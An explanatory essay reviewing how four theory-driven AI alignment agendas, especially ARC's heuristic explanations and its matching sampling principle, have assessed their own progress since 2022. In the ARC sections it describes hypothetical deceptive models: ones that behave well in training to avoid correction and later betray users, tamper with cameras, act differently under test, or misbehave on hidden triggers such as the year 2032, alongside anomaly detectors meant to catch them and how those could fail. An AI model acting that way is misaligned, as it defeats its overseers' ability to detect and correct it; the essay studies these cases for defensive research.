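# How four theory-based AI alignment agendas have judged their own progress since 2022

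## The four research agendas and their public record

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Most people who work on it adjust existing systems, watch what goes wrong and adjust again. A much smaller group thinks alignment also needs a scientific theory of how neural networks work, or of the concepts and values they learn. Four such research agendas had formed by late 2023: heuristic explanations, natural abstractions, shard theory and developmental interpretability. Each would improve safety only if its theory is both true and usable, and finding that out may take many years. In the meantime, their proponents have judged their own work in published plans, forecasts and progress reports.

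### How training works, and what tests leave open

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Before training, these numbers are random and the output is useless. The developers choose a loss, a score of how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. At each step, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in each parameter and η is the step size. After many steps, the network does well on the examples, using rules that nobody wrote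 and that can't simply be read off the parameters.

Developers test a model on examples it has not met before. Good results show that it generalises to inputs of the same kind, but these tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will find no failures about 99% of the time, yet the model will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that random sampling is an extremely slow way to measure the rate of catastrophes when they are rare. He adds that even a very well-engineered automatic checker may pass a catastrophic output if the model under test is smarter than the checker.

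More tests of the same kind would not fix the rest. Suppose a program learns to play a platform game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same score in every training level, and in every test level that resembles them. The two rules produce different behaviour only when someone moves the coin, and by then the program may be in use. A model that can distinguish a test from real use is a worse case, because it may behave well only in tests.

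Researchers disagree about whether any of this calls for a theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists assumptions behind the usual approach, including that progress is generally smooth, that language models do not seem very dangerous, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If these assumptions hold, failures will tend to be small and appear early, and developers can correct them as they occur.

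John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued the opposite in *The Plan* (2021). In his view, iteration helps only people who can tell when a change has brought them closer to the goal, and he thought nobody understood alignment well enough to do that. He compared it to trying to reach the moon by making longer and longer glider flights. He also distrusted curves fitted to the behaviour of past networks, because they stop working when an engineer builds something outside the range of the data, whereas an explanation of why a property arises can carry over to a new design.

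Jesse Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared AI to steam engines, which people needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. But engineers had run and improved steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of them in 1824. They could do so because a burst boiler was visible and did its damage in one place. The case for theory is strongest if the failures of advanced AI will be hidden, or too large to learn from.

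### The four bets

ARC, a non-profit, pursues heuristic explanations. Its work rests on the bet that a network's behaviour always has a formal explanation, at most about as large as the network, that an algorithm can use to predict what the network will do, including rare failures. People need not be able to understand the explanation, whereas nearly all other work on the insides of networks aims for partial human understanding. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry on the website of Arb Research's survey, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this, and lists Neyman, Mark Xu, Victor Lecomte and George Robinson among them.

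Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell work on natural abstractions. They bet that very different minds, human or artificial, come to use many of the same concepts because the world determines which summaries are useful. Their standard example is a box of gas. The molecules move chaotically, so after a short time any observer, however intelligent, can use past measurements to predict only what follows from the gas's energy, volume and number of particles. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth described how researchers with a mathematical theory of such concepts could look inside an AI, find a concept worth aiming at, and redirect the system's search towards it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* again estimates one to ten full-time researchers, including a few people besides these two.

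Shard theory began in 2022 with Alex Turner and Quintin Pope. They argue that rewarding a system builds up many separate influences on its decisions, or shards, each active in particular contexts, rather than the single goal of getting reward. They think human values form in much the same way. If so, developers who understood the process could cultivate good values without first writing down a perfect goal. Shard theory has no organisation of its own, and its size in 2025 is hard to estimate. Arb Research places Turner at Google DeepMind and lists him under several other headings, for work on steering models and on their training data.

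Timaeus, a research organisation that launched in October 2023, is the main organisation in developmental interpretability. Its approach depends on singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. If SLT describes real networks, the structures that form during training leave measurable traces. Researchers could use these traces to connect training data to the resulting behaviour, or to catch a dangerous development while it is under way. Timaeus started as a remote organisation, and when it advertised for researchers and engineers in early 2025, it expected to settle in Berkeley or London. Arb Research's estimate of 10 to 50 full-time researchers covers the whole area, including academics with no stake in whether Timaeus's approach succeeds.

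Added together, the three estimates come to somewhere between 12 and 70 people. Arb Research counts more than 500 on the adjust-and-correct approach.

The four agendas are also not fully independent. Wentworth, in *The Plan* (2025), calls SLT "or something like it" a probable foundation for his work on how networks represent the world. If SLT failed on real networks, that would therefore set back both his agenda and SLT's, though not equally.

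### Four things that progress reports mix

There are usually several answers to how well one of these agendas is going. One is a research forecast, which is how long the proponents expect their own work to take. Another is an AI forecast, which is how long they expect until AI reaches some stated level. A third is a milestone, a result they name in advance so that reaching or missing it shows whether the work is on course. A fourth is a pivot, a publicly stated change in the agenda's goal, method or main activity. An agenda can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

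In his report for 2022, *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth says the work is going "Pretty well!" He had expected the research to take about eight years from 2021, three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. His median forecast for AI had been 10 to 15 years, and much of his optimism came from expecting the theory to be ready before it was needed. He had planned to have a set of efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, but writes that this "basically didn't happen". He had also been aiming for an AI that learns human values in full, but now wanted to find out by experiment which of several possible targets an AI's internal concepts can express.

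Wentworth did not lengthen his research forecast after missing the milestone. He subtracted the year that had passed, leaving seven years. This may have been reasonable, because he reports faster theoretical progress than he expected and says that conferences and training newcomers had taken much of his time. Still, "pretty well" is his assessment of the plan as a whole, including its most checkable item, which had failed.

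An agenda can also change because AI forecasts change, even without new research results. In its review *Timaeus in 2024*, Timaeus reported that it had spread its research so that some of it would be useful on short timelines and some on long ones. That decision responds to uncertainty about AI and is not evidence for or against SLT.

### Self-reports as evidence

Most of this record consists of posts on two linked internet forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, written by people with a stake in the research they are judging. Some of the posts also serve as recruitment notices. *Competing with sampling*, for example, invites readers to apply for a job at ARC before presenting the mathematics. These interests are a reason to give an admitted failure more weight than a cheerful summary, though they don't make the reports false.

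The timing of a forecast matters too. Wentworth says he privately made his eight-year estimate in 2021, but he published it only in 2022, when he also judged that he was on pace to meet it. The 2021 statements that readers could hold him to were vaguer: he gave a better than even chance of success before advanced AI arrived, and he hoped to have working algorithms within months.

Some work has not been written up. Wentworth's 2022 report mentions an experiment on an image-generating network that "worked quite well" but gives no details. Neyman described ARC's 2025 results before they were ready for publication. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC said that its two most recent public overviews lacked much of what it had come to regard as central, so an outsider who relied on them would have been judging an older agenda. A lack of publications is even harder to interpret, since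 it can mean failure, a change of interest or a busy year.

Outside review of the agendas has been limited. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and concedes that it mostly captures work that is already easy to write papers about, which puts early theory at a disadvantage. Readers sometimes object in the comments. One replied to the 2025 report that Wentworth did not seem to be moving fast enough given his stated beliefs, but admitted to not having followed the research closely since mid-2024. The better-informed critics tend to be former insiders such as David Matolcsi, who left ARC and wrote a series of posts on the obstacles its agenda faces. ARC drew attention to the series on its website.

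The main entries in the record are these. The one for shard theory is a third party's list of work and not a self-assessment.

| When | Agenda | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Natural abstractions | *The Plan*: on pace for the research forecast, one milestone missed, target broadened |
| December 2023 | Natural abstractions | *The Plan*: abstraction is a bottleneck for many different alignment plans |
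| February 2024 | Developmental interpretability | Timaeus: first report on its opening question, whether SLT is useful in deep learning |
| End of 2024 | Natural abstractions | Wentworth puts the chance of a good outcome below 50% |
| Early 2025 | Developmental interpretability | Timaeus: key predictions verified, methods working on models with billions of parameters |
| 2025 | Shard theory | Arb Research: Turner's listed work is on steering and training data |
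| November 2025 | Heuristic explanations | ARC: fastest progress since at least 2022, after a change of goal |
| End of 2025 | Natural abstractions | *The Plan*: one major foothold gained, the next not yet found |
| By April 2026 | Developmental interpretability | Murfet, an SLT theorist, helps launch a new venture, Resolution: alignment "is not on track" |
| 2026 | Heuristic explanations | ARC: concrete problems have made the overall aim clearer |
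| By August 2026 | Heuristic explanations | ARC's returning executive director plans a six-month push on an "ambitious bet" |

The four agendas take different approaches to long-term theoretical research that may not succeed. Since 2025, ARC has tested whether estimates it deduces from a network's structure can match or beat random sampling using the same amount of computation, a test that a method can clearly fail. Neyman credits most of the year's progress to this change. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's earlier aim of getting a model to report information it holds but leaves out of its answers as sensible philosophy that was hard to turn into experiments.

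Wentworth and Lorell keep working on what they call a robust bottleneck, a problem that blocks so many plans that solving it should help whichever plan remains viable. When Wentworth changed his target in 2022, his daily research stayed the same, and he took this as a sign that he had chosen the problem well. Choosing problems this way protects slow work from changes of fashion, but it also means that the failure of any one plan is weak evidence about whether the work is worth continuing.

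Turner moved from theory to experiments. His papers on Arb Research's list include one on steering Google's Gemini models and one on whether training models on writing about misaligned AI makes them misaligned. The list shows what he worked on, but not whether he thought shard theory had failed or had served its purpose by suggesting the experiments.

Timaeus planned to verify SLT, scale it up and then apply it. In *Timaeus's First Four Months*, Hoogland (2024) described the organisation's initial doubts about whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. A year later, Timaeus considered its main worries about scale settled and turned to techniques for the safety of current and near-future models. Its agenda had the most orderly sequence of questions of the four, and it left the hardest, whether the measurements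 make any system safer, until last.

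## Heuristic explanations at ARC, 2022 to early 2025

ARC's agenda grew out of a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to accurately report the information inside it, even when people can't check the report. In the standard example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a neural network predicts what they will show over the next hour. The network might predict pictures of a safe diamond either because the diamond will be safe or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Someone who sees only the predicted pictures can't tell the two cases apart, although the network's calculations are different.

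Developers could train the network to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on examples where people know the answer. But as in the game with the coin, two rules would do equally well in training. The network could answer from its own information about the diamond, or it could predict what a person looking at the cameras would say. The answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and nobody can label those examples correctly.

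ARC's notice for an early 2022 hiring round, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, gives its aim as finding alignment strategies that keep working however far developers scale up machine learning and however the resulting models work internally. So ARC couldn't assume that networks store knowledge in a tidy form or that people could understand it. The original report on the problem had covered many approaches. By late 2022, according to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC had spent a year moving almost all its effort to one of them, looking for the reasons behind a network's predictions.

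### Arguments that stop short of proof

ARC first had to settle what would count as a reason. A proof would count, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, doubted that anyone can reasonably expect proofs even of simple facts about very small models. They turned to the reasoning mathematicians use when they believe something they can't prove. Much of it depends on estimating the chance that A and B are both true by multiplying their probabilities when you know of no connection between them.

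The first example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime did not affect the chance that x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The same reasoning predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

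In fact, whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If x is not a multiple of 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and later primes have similar factors. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%. Adding up the corrected density over every number to a million gives about 8,248 pairs, which is within 1% of the true count of 8,169. The estimate takes only a few lines of arithmetic, even though nobody had proved that there are infinitely many twin primes when Christiano and his co-authors wrote.

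The same reasoning can fail. Its first step, applied to x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair must be even and 2 is the only even prime. A heuristic argument is therefore always open to revision.

ARC wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that could do this kind of reasoning. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments, return a best guess of the quantity, and revise that guess if given another argument. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that the estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate.

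Their best attempt followed a calculation step by step, tracking the average of each internal value, how much it varies (its variance), and how strongly each pair of values moves together (their covariance). Tracking every pair is slow, so a faster version tracks only some pairs and treats the others as unrelated. Suppose five values each have a variance of 1, and each neighbouring pair has a covariance of 0.9. Add the first, third and fifth values and subtract the other two. The fast method puts the variance of the result at 5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2, which is impossible, because a variance is an average of squares. Filling in the missing covariances with plausible values gives about 1. The three researchers could do this for a simple chain but not in general, and their priority became finding an algorithm without this flaw. In 2023, ARC offered a prize for solving two problems about filling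 in missing entries in tables of numbers. It closed the contest after receiving some useful submissions but no complete solution.

Valid arguments can also mislead if someone presents them selectively. For example, if a long sum consists of terms that are each +1 or −1, someone who reveals only the positive terms can push an honest estimator's guess far too high without saying anything false. This matters for ARC because it wants to find explanations by automatic search, and a search may favour arguments that push the estimate one way.

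### The bet that surprising behaviour has a reason

Even a perfect estimator would be of little use if no one could write down why networks behave as they do. ARC is confident that such reasons exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. A trained network is also a mathematical object, and its low loss would be an outrageous coincidence in a network with random parameters.

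ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are arrangements of logic gates that turn a string of bits into another string of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. The conjecture concerns whether a circuit on 3n bits turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of leading to such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about e to the power −2ⁿ, or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Yet in some circuits, none of them does, and for good reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

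The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. ARC chose 99% because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and ARC's own researchers believe is false. At 99%, the program only needs to detect some structure that could produce the property and that random circuits almost never have, rather than prove that the circuit has the property.

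ARC said that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and move to a new research direction. Few research groups are this clear about what would change their minds. But the condition is hard to apply, because ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, and concedes that it might be true for unsatisfying reasons. There is little evidence so far. ARC's researchers examined small circuits with the property and immediately saw why they had it, but large circuits may be different. They also reported that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false.

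Circuits also differ from neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) narrowed the gap by proving that very wide networks with random parameters have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Such networks could replace random circuits in ARC's version of the conjecture. But the result covers only untrained networks, so it does not address ARC's bet about what networks learn in training.

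### Training an explanation beside the model

A full explanation of a large network would be far too big to write by hand, so ARC planned to train one, much as developers train the network itself. This would require a mathematical language for explanations and a way to score them. ARC's best guess for the language was a probability model of which values occur inside the network and which occur together. To score explanations, ARC proposed surprise accounting, which adds how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the network's behaviour remains once you have the explanation. Simply listing the network's outputs would not improve the score, because the list would be as surprising as the outputs themselves.

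While gradient descent adjusted the network, a second search would adjust the explanation to match, using a modest fraction of the compute needed for training. The explanation would first account for the network's low loss in general. When developers later trained the network for particular tasks, they would adapt the explanation to particular behaviours. Other programs would then use it for one of two purposes.

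### Flagging the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch outputs that look fine but arise in an unusual way. For the diamond, the procedure in ARC's 2022 account goes roughly like this:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and tampering is very rare, making up less than some small fraction ε.
2. Find an explanation of why the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in these cases. It will usually combine many mechanisms.
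3. Consider every selection of these mechanisms that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. In a new case, check whether each selection also accounts for the safe-looking picture. If even one does not, treat the picture as suspect.

Tampering explains less than ε of the original behaviour, so at least one of the selections leaves it out, and a picture that results from tampering will fail the last check. ARC hoped that the same procedure would catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, because its later misbehaviour would come from a different mechanism.

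The procedure may flag legitimate defences as well as tampering. If the collected cases include no robbery attempts, an AI that stops a real robber with a clever defence keeps the diamond safe for a reason not found in those cases. ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fake each of them. ARC put this idea aside until it knew what form its explanations would take.

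David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, did not think ARC had solved the problem by the time he left. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he feared constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He also described ARC's later idea of imagining that half of the AI's actions were removed. If the actions were honest, the diamond may disappear but the cameras will still agree, whereas if they were tampering, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi called this clever but gave a case where it fails, which ARC had no answer to. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's honest work also makes the cameras disagree.

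He was just as doubtful about betrayal. A scheming model that behaves well in training and later turns on its users may do both for the same reason, to gain power. Whether its betrayal counts as unusual depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons, and ARC had no working algorithm to determine this.

Other researchers have tried simpler detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. This suggests that detecting anomalies is hard without ARC's explanations, though it does not test those explanations, which did not yet exist.

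### Estimating failures nobody has seen

The other purpose is low probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely defined source of inputs and a test for some bad output, researchers estimate how often the output will occur, even when it is too rare to show up in samples. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a trigger that might almost never appear in tests today but would be very common in 2032.

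One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into several more common ones. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a message has three properties, each of which appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three will appear together in about 8 of every trillion samples. That estimate would be far too low if people who write messages with one of the properties also tend to include the others. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) reports that ARC accepted this limit because it thought an estimate needs to reflect only the connections that the model has picked up. Matolcsi said that after more than a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that standard meant.

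The estimate could also guide training. In a procedure described in a comment under the 2023 notice *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, one program searches for a kind of situation in which catastrophe seems relatively likely, the estimator assigns a probability to the catastrophe, and gradient descent adjusts the model to lower that probability. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this wouldn't require an input that actually causes a catastrophe.

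Matolcsi's counterexample, which he credits to Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody had factored this very large number, so developers couldn't write the factors into a test. A program that generates possible inputs would have an astronomically small chance of including them, so the estimated risk would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated method, which it did not have.

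*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the only direct experiment, which compared two approaches on small language models with one to four layers. One searched for inputs that lead to the rare output and corrected for having searched. The other, closer to ARC's ideas, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extended it to values that had not occurred. This second approach did better than random sampling but worse than the search.

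ARC reported both halves of this result and noted that, in theory, the search must fail in some cases. Matolcsi called the result negative, though he added that it came from first experiments and settled nothing. His description is fairer for the models in the study, since the search was available there and worked better. We can learn little from the result about the cases that worry ARC most, in which no one can find an input that triggers the failure.

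### How ARC described its progress

At the end of 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them for anomaly detection. It hoped to publish a better algorithm soon. It said there was a "good chance" that the remaining step, finding explanations for real model behaviour, would not be possible by its plan or any other. It was still optimistic, partly because if it got stuck only at that step, it would still have reduced a vague problem about honesty to a precise one about algorithms.

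Christiano and his co-authors had also proposed a way to measure progress. They planned to collect many convincing heuristic arguments, keep some private, and test any proposed estimator on the private ones. An estimator would show progress if it accepted the good arguments and still accepted them after being given bad ones.

In October 2024, in *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its original report on latent knowledge. Its research now depended almost entirely on heuristic explanations. According to the overview, surprise accounting was still informal, with many details to fill in, and ARC did not know how to stop a search from selecting misleading arguments or how to direct its effort towards the behaviours that matter. Several of these gaps dated from 2022, so ARC had learned more about what it needed but did not yet have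 a central method.

One reader of the overview compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computational rules. The reader thought heuristic arguments were worth studying, but saw no strong evidence that a whole alignment plan should be based on them. Jacob Hilton, who works at ARC, called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but thought ARC had focused too much on one very specific version of it.

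Matolcsi gives the clearest odds. He reports that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, which he thought would be plenty to justify the work. He put the chance at about zero. Neither estimate is based on much calculation, and the first is secondhand, but the disagreement is real.

By then, according to Matolcsi, ARC had given its general language for heuristic arguments lower priority. It was studying small networks on exactly defined tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers tried to calculate a network's accuracy from its parameters, then checked the answer by sampling. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several such networks on different tasks. ARC later released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with only 8 to 1,408 parameters each, as hard test cases for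 anyone who hopes to understand networks completely.

### Matolcsi's objections to the plan

Matolcsi had volunteered to write up ARC's plans while he worked there, but he never managed to state them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest view of them. He acknowledges that his criticism may therefore rest on misunderstandings. But he spent more than a year at a small organisation and still couldn't reproduce its plan, so much of the plan was probably not yet definite enough to test.

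His greatest worry was about facts that a network absorbs from its data. A language model that reads "Barack" will often predict "Obama". The full reason lies in American history, and no analysis of the network's parameters will recover it, so the explanation has to accept the pattern as an unexplained empirical regularity. But if an explanation may assume that, it is unclear why it may not also assume that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. An explanation that did so would miss the deception it was supposed to reveal.

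ARC's answer at the time was to use the scoring rule to choose which parts of a behaviour to explain within a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi thought this choice, called capacity allocation, was crucial and that nobody knew how to make it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search for the best explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached the model's plans to deceive. ARC considered working backwards from a slow but reliable detector of catastrophes, so that the search would cover only the parts of the model that mattered, but Matolcsi said there was no actual plan for doing this.

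He had a related worry about explanations that appeal to goals. You can expect to find food in a shop because competent staff have the job of stocking it, without knowing the route of each lorry. In a world full of people and other agents, you couldn't explain much without such shortcuts. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guarded the diamond or stole it. ARC would have to allow some explanations that appeal to goals and forbid others, and Matolcsi never learned how it would decide which to allow.

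The plan also requires ARC to be present when training starts. If a company builds its new systems on a network that it trained years ago, the explanation will not cover the period when most of the network's structure formed. Matolcsi thought ARC's position was that this might be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new network from scratch.

### What the replies settle

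In 2025, Hilton responded by defending a smaller goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected it to be useful for something, just as a complete mechanistic account of a network would be, even if anomaly detection and low probability estimation had to change. Matolcsi replied that even this goal needed a treatment of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton largely agreed, because he accepted that any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. He still preferred to develop explanations first, but now thought ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent. The smaller goal makes the plan less dependent on its two original uses, but Matolcsi's main objection still applies.

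Christiano left ARC in 2024, returned in 2026, and then gave a bolder answer. ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts as brute, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. He agreed that this was dangerous, since ARC might then treat "the model tells the truth" as brute too. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent, ARC should be able to work that out from the program, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. ARC would treat only facts about data from an unknown source as brute.

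He also said that ARC no longer seems to need capacity allocation for its explanations. Under the new plan, a network with a trillion parameters gets one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that records its structure. An estimator uses this explanation to answer questions about the network, using more computing time when a question needs more detail. The explanation can leave out the endless unimportant details because the estimator works them out when needed. ARC's comparison with random sampling tests estimators of this kind.

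This answers Matolcsi's objection about where to draw the line, at least inside a computational system. ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by calling the result an empirical regularity. But ARC has yet to show that it can meet this commitment. Finding the structure of a trained network is still the hard part, and in 2026 ARC described its ideas about this as half-baked and said it did not fully understand even one non-trivial example. The plan can do without capacity allocation only if a network-sized explanation can capture all the structure that matters. Christiano acknowledges that his changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

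For real data, Christiano would first learn simple facts about the world and then derive the model's behaviour from them. One such fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts should not adopt it as a starting point. This is a good reason to expect the search to treat the two differently, though ARC has not tested it. Christiano grants that researchers would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn, so part of the capacity problem remains. He thinks ARC could test the idea quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC can't do that yet, so Matolcsi's central objection remains unresolved.

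Christiano partly concedes the objection about goals. If an AI builds another AI to do its work, he says, the first AI will be unsure whether the second is aligned, and ARC can't promise otherwise. His concession narrows what the agenda is supposed to deliver but leaves open how an explanation should treat an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras. ARC also still needs to watch training from the start. It notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The workings of a finished network might be just as unreadable, so ARC wants to record the structure while it forms.

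Anomaly detection has fared worst. In the 2026 account, an ARC researcher wrote that he could not explain even roughly how it would work, and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Some of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly put it off while trying to understand why models get low loss. Matolcsi told Christiano that he no longer followed the work closely enough to argue.

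## ARC's new test since 2025: matching random sampling

Until 2025, ARC's researchers could check an estimate against the truth, but they had no standard for how accurate it should be or how much computing it could use. In *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman described the standard ARC adopted that year. An estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. ARC can check this by experiment or by proof. The task is also close to ARC's safety goal of estimating the probability that a model will do something catastrophic.

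### A failure with three conditions

Neyman illustrates why knowing structure helps with an automatic checker that flags catastrophic outputs. Suppose it flags an output only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. A researcher who can see this in the checker, and can see from the model that the conditions are independent, can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. A rough estimate takes about 3 million samples, a million for each condition. Someone without this knowledge would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single flagged output. At a billion samples a second, that would take 32 years, compared with three thousandths of a second for the researcher who knows the structure.

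The estimate is only as accurate as the independence assumption. Neyman calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to contain far more complicated structure.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle (MSP). Take a network M with parameters θ, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random x once someone has fixed c. According to the MSP, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most of order |θ|, the length of the parameters. For every tolerance ε above zero, G must then meet three conditions:

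- **Time.** G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- **Error.** On average over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. In symbols, E_c[(G − E_x[M])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M)].
- **Method.** G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it reasons from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples.

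The first two conditions describe what sampling already achieves. If you average N random outputs, the expected squared error is the variance divided by N, so 1/ε² samples reduce it to ε² times the variance. For ε = 0.01, that means running the network 10,000 times. If the output is equally likely to be yes or no, the variance is 1/4 and the estimate will typically be off by half a percentage point.

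Neyman's first version of the principle had no context, so the explanation π could simply contain the network's average output, and G could copy it without any understanding. A random context c prevents this. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, too many to fit in an explanation the size of the network. G has to get them from something more compact, which ARC takes to be the network's structure.

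The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, which keeps its older plan of building the explanation during training. The algorithm that builds π may use about as much computing as the training itself, which could double the cost of training a model. Neyman considers that a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

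An example shows why deduction might keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC reasons that a gap this large can't be an accident, so something in the circuit must explain it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes them agree more often than the simple estimate allows for. In that case, π can include this fact, and G can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

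Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so π only lists the bits that matter, and G has to check the combinations. If G has time to check only 512, it treats the rest as evenly split. Its squared error is then about a quarter of the squared error of sampling with 512 runs. Cases like this, where the improvement is modest, are why ARC's general conjecture is only that G can match sampling.

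Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare failures, though. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening and the compute budget allows a million samples. Sampling's typical error is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the probability being estimated. An estimator that always answered "zero" would be accurate enough to match sampling. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This hope is separate from the MSP, and the safety benefit depends on its being correct.

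### What "mechanistic" leaves open

Ordinary sampling satisfies the MSP's conditions on time and error, so the MSP would be trivially true without the third condition, which requires the method to be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined that term.

Neyman explains it with the example of a network that takes n bits as input. A simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and G has no other information about its structure. G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because it has no reason to infer the other outputs from the ones it has checked. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation, and G has to receive it before it may answer 1.

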